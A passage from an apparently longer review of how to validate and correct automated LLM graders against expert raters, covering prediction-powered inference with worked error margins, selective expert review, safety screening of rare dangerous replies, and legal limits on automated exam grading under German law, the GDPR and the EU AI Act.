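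When human raters barely agree with each other, passing the test is very weak evidence that a grader can replace them. In simulations, a grader that answered at random began to pass once alpha among the human raters fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise using the test only if alpha is at least 0.2. The three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies had an alpha below zero on four of their eight scales, so the team would have to fix the rubric for those scales before testing a grader on them.

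### Correcting a grader with a small expert sample

A grader that fails these tests can still be useful if experts measure its errors. In 2023, Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference, which combines a small set of human labels with machine predictions for a much larger set. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes the method's growing use in evaluating AI.

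Suppose a grader passes 80% of 10,000 answers, and experts regrade a random 200. The grader was too lenient on 12% of the 200, passing answers that the experts failed, and too strict on 2%. The corrected pass rate is

80% − 12% + 2% = 70%.

To find the uncertainty, count each lenient error as 1, each strict error as −1 and each agreement as 0. The average is 0.10 and the variance is 0.12 + 0.02 − 0.10² = 0.13. The grader's own pass rate adds a little uncertainty, because the 10,000 answers are themselves a sample. The 95% margin of error is

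1.96 × √(0.13 / 200 + 0.16 / 10,000) = 0.051, or about 5 points.

With only the 200 expert grades, the estimate would still be 70%, but the margin would be

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 200) = 0.064, or 6.4 points.

Without the automated grader, experts would have to grade about 315 answers to reach the smaller margin. The grader's 10,000 grades therefore save experts from grading about 120 more answers.

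The gain shrinks quickly as agreement falls. In every row of the table, the grader passes 80% and the experts pass 70%. The last column uses a refinement called PPI++, which gives the grader less weight when it predicts the experts' grades poorly.

| Too lenient | Too strict | Kappa | Margin of error | Extra expert grades | Extra grades with PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0.74 | 4.2 points | 250 | 270 |
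| 12% | 2% | 0.63 | 5.1 points | 120 | 140 |
| 15% | 5% | 0.47 | 6.1 points | 20 | 60 |
| 17% | 7% | 0.37 | 6.7 points | −20 | 30 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.21 | 7.5 points | −60 | 10 |

In the last two rows, the basic method is less precise than using the expert marks alone. When the grader and the experts pass the same share of answers, the basic method helps only if kappa is above 0.5. HealthBench's grader is below that, at roughly 0.42. With PRBench's grader, at 0.60, 200 expert marks would give the same precision as about 250 expert marks alone.

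Disagreement among experts also limits the gain. Chance-corrected agreement between two HealthBench physicians is about 0.38. If a grader predicted a physician's marks as well as a second physician does, 200 physician marks would, even with PPI++, give only the precision of about 230 marks without the grader. A human-level grader therefore saves very little expert time on such a task if the aim is a precise pass rate.

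The correction is valid only if the experts regrade a random sample. Each model also needs its own correction, because a grader can be more lenient toward some models than others. Regrading 200 answers from each of the 13 models in Legal Research Bench would take one attorney about 205 hours at JudgmentBench's pace, nearly half the time needed to grade everything.

The margin of error also doesn't account for which expert was chosen. The two clinicians in Afrasyab's study passed 52% and 70% of the same replies. Correcting a grader against one clinician instead of the other would change the estimate by 18 points, and neither estimate's margin of error would reflect that difference.

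### Sending doubtful cases to experts

The correction fixes the average but not the individual grades. In the example, about 1,200 of the 8,000 answers that the grader passed should have failed, but nobody knows which ones. Developers can try to find them by sending doubtful answers to experts, and use the automated grades for the rest.

Sending experts only the grades an automated grader is unsure of works only if its doubt predicts its errors. Nagl cites a physics exam on which such selective grading raised agreement with human graders. On a calculus exam, however, people had to grade about 70% of items before the results reached human accuracy. Nagl adds that confidently wrong grades do the most harm, and a confidence threshold never catches them. He would therefore also send the examiner any script with an unforeseen line of argument, an internal contradiction or a grade near the pass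 mark, however confident the grader is.

Physicians' disagreements on HealthBench were hard to predict, though they were more common when the question lacked information. Among the 8,526 cases with labels for uncertainty, sending every case with missing information to an expert would mean reviewing 40% of them and would catch about 59% of the disagreements, compared with 40% if the same number of cases were chosen at random. Physicians added the labels by hand, so automatic labeling would probably do worse. A grader's mistakes may also be easier or harder to predict than physicians' disagreements.

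Experts should also check a random sample of the answers that nobody flagged. Otherwise the developer learns the grader's error rate only for doubtful cases.

### Four uses and what they demand

| Use | What has to be right | Most damaging error | What experts do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | Their order | Leniency that differs between models | Regrade models with close scores |
| Estimating a pass rate | The average | Leniency on average | Regrade a random sample |
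| Clearing a product on safety | The rate of rare, dangerous answers | Passing a dangerous answer | Supply dangerous examples and review flagged answers |
| Deciding one person's case | That one decision | Any serious error | Make the decision |

Ranking models is the least demanding use of an automated grader because errors that affect every model equally cancel out. If one model leads another by 20 points, a moderately biased grader will usually get the order right. But with 200 regraded answers per model and the error rates in the example, the difference between two corrected pass rates has a margin of error of about 7 points, so experts' time is best spent on models whose pass rates are close. The method in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* is designed for rankings in which earlier results determine which pair of models people compare next.

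An estimated pass rate needs the correction above, even if the grader puts every model in the right order.

Judging whether a product is safe is much harder because rare failures barely affect overall agreement. Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies to users in crisis are dangerous, and a grader catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the safe replies. Experts would read only the 278 flagged replies, and the grader would classify about 98% of all replies correctly. But it would miss 20 dangerous replies, and a random check of 200 unflagged replies would have a 66% chance of finding none of them. Experts would need to check about 1,350 unflagged replies to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

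Testing the grader on replies that experts have already judged dangerous is more efficient. If it caught 80 of 100, the 95% interval for its detection rate would run from about 71% to 87%. The examples need to be as subtle as real failures, but if 1 in 100 ordinary replies is dangerous, experts would have to read about 10,000 to collect 100 examples. Deliberately provoking bad replies is faster but may produce more obvious failures. High agreement with experts can't replace this test. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* found that a grader came nearly as close to the physicians' consensus as a typical physician did, but states that its results "do not establish clinical safety".

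An error rate across thousands of answers gives little assurance about one person's case. Nagl makes this point about selective grading, whose guarantee holds on average over many scripts but not for any one candidate.

### What the law requires in exams

Nagl's October 2026 review concludes that the best-supported design for legal benchmarks is an automated grader that uses an expert rubric and is checked against legal experts. The case for automated grading is strongest for feedback on practice exams, where a wrong grade does a student little harm and individual feedback from humans has improved law students' grades. No one has tested whether feedback written by a model helps them learn, and an overly generous grade could mislead them.

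Nagl, who works on rubric-based graders himself, supports using automated graders only as assistants when exam credit is at stake. He found no study that validates grading for credit without an examiner. A grader could act as a second reader that flags scripts where its grade differs from the examiner's. When researchers reviewed the largest discrepancies on US law exams, they found errors by both the professor and the model.

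German examination law would rule out full automation even if the grader were very accurate, because the examiner must personally read every script and evaluate it independently. The automated grade can serve as a draft, but it cannot be used to send only the doubtful scripts to the examiner.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation separately gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law with safeguards, or based on explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if someone else relies heavily on it to decide. An examiner who simply adopts the model's grade may therefore not count as meaningful human involvement. None of the exceptions removes the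 German duty of personal evaluation.

The EU AI Act also classifies systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. From December 2, 2027, a university that uses one must keep logs, tell candidates about the system and assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to intervene.

These duties protect candidates only if examiners notice when the grader is wrong. Nagl says it is untested whether examiners notice the grader's confident mistakes, and suggests that they form their own view of a script before they see the proposed grade. Developers who grade AI answers for a benchmark don't face the same limits, because the grades aren't used to make decisions about a person.

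### When models outscore the experts

ChatGPT for Clinicians outscored physicians on HealthBench Professional, which raises the question of why physicians should correct an automated grader. In the worked example, experts and the grader both marked 200 answers, and the grader passed 24 that the experts failed. If the grader was right about 12 of those 24, the true pass rate is 76%, which is closer to the uncorrected estimate of 80% than to the corrected estimate of 70%, and outside the corrected estimate's margin of error.

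Better models may also be better graders. Nagl cites evidence that models grade answers most accurately when they can answer the question themselves. But neither replacement test can show that a grader is more accurate than the whole panel, because both tests measure it against the panel's grades. Showing this would require an independent standard, such as a patient's outcome or the correct labels for the photographs.

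Expert labels are still useful despite the physicians' lower score, since the score itself is based on expert labels. The physicians who wrote the rubrics worked in groups and could catch each other's mistakes, while a physician who answers or grades alone has no such check. As models improve, a quick grade from one expert loses value before other kinds of labels do.

Experts can also check things they might not have thought of themselves. A physician who has forgotten a drug interaction can still look it up when an automated grader mentions it. Experts could first grade without seeing the automated grade, then read the grader's objections and revise their own grade if they choose. Comparing the first grade with the automated one would measure agreement without the grader's influence. The revised grade would be a better reference label if the experts checked each objection against a source.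 It could be worse if they deferred to a confident but mistaken grader, so the procedure needs testing on answers with known errors.

Other labels record a choice of standard, which more knowledge doesn't settle. One psychiatrist insisted that chatbots remind users that they aren't talking to a professional, but such reminders might put some users off. The people responsible for the product still have to decide how much risk to those users to accept, even if a model knows more psychiatry than the psychiatrist.
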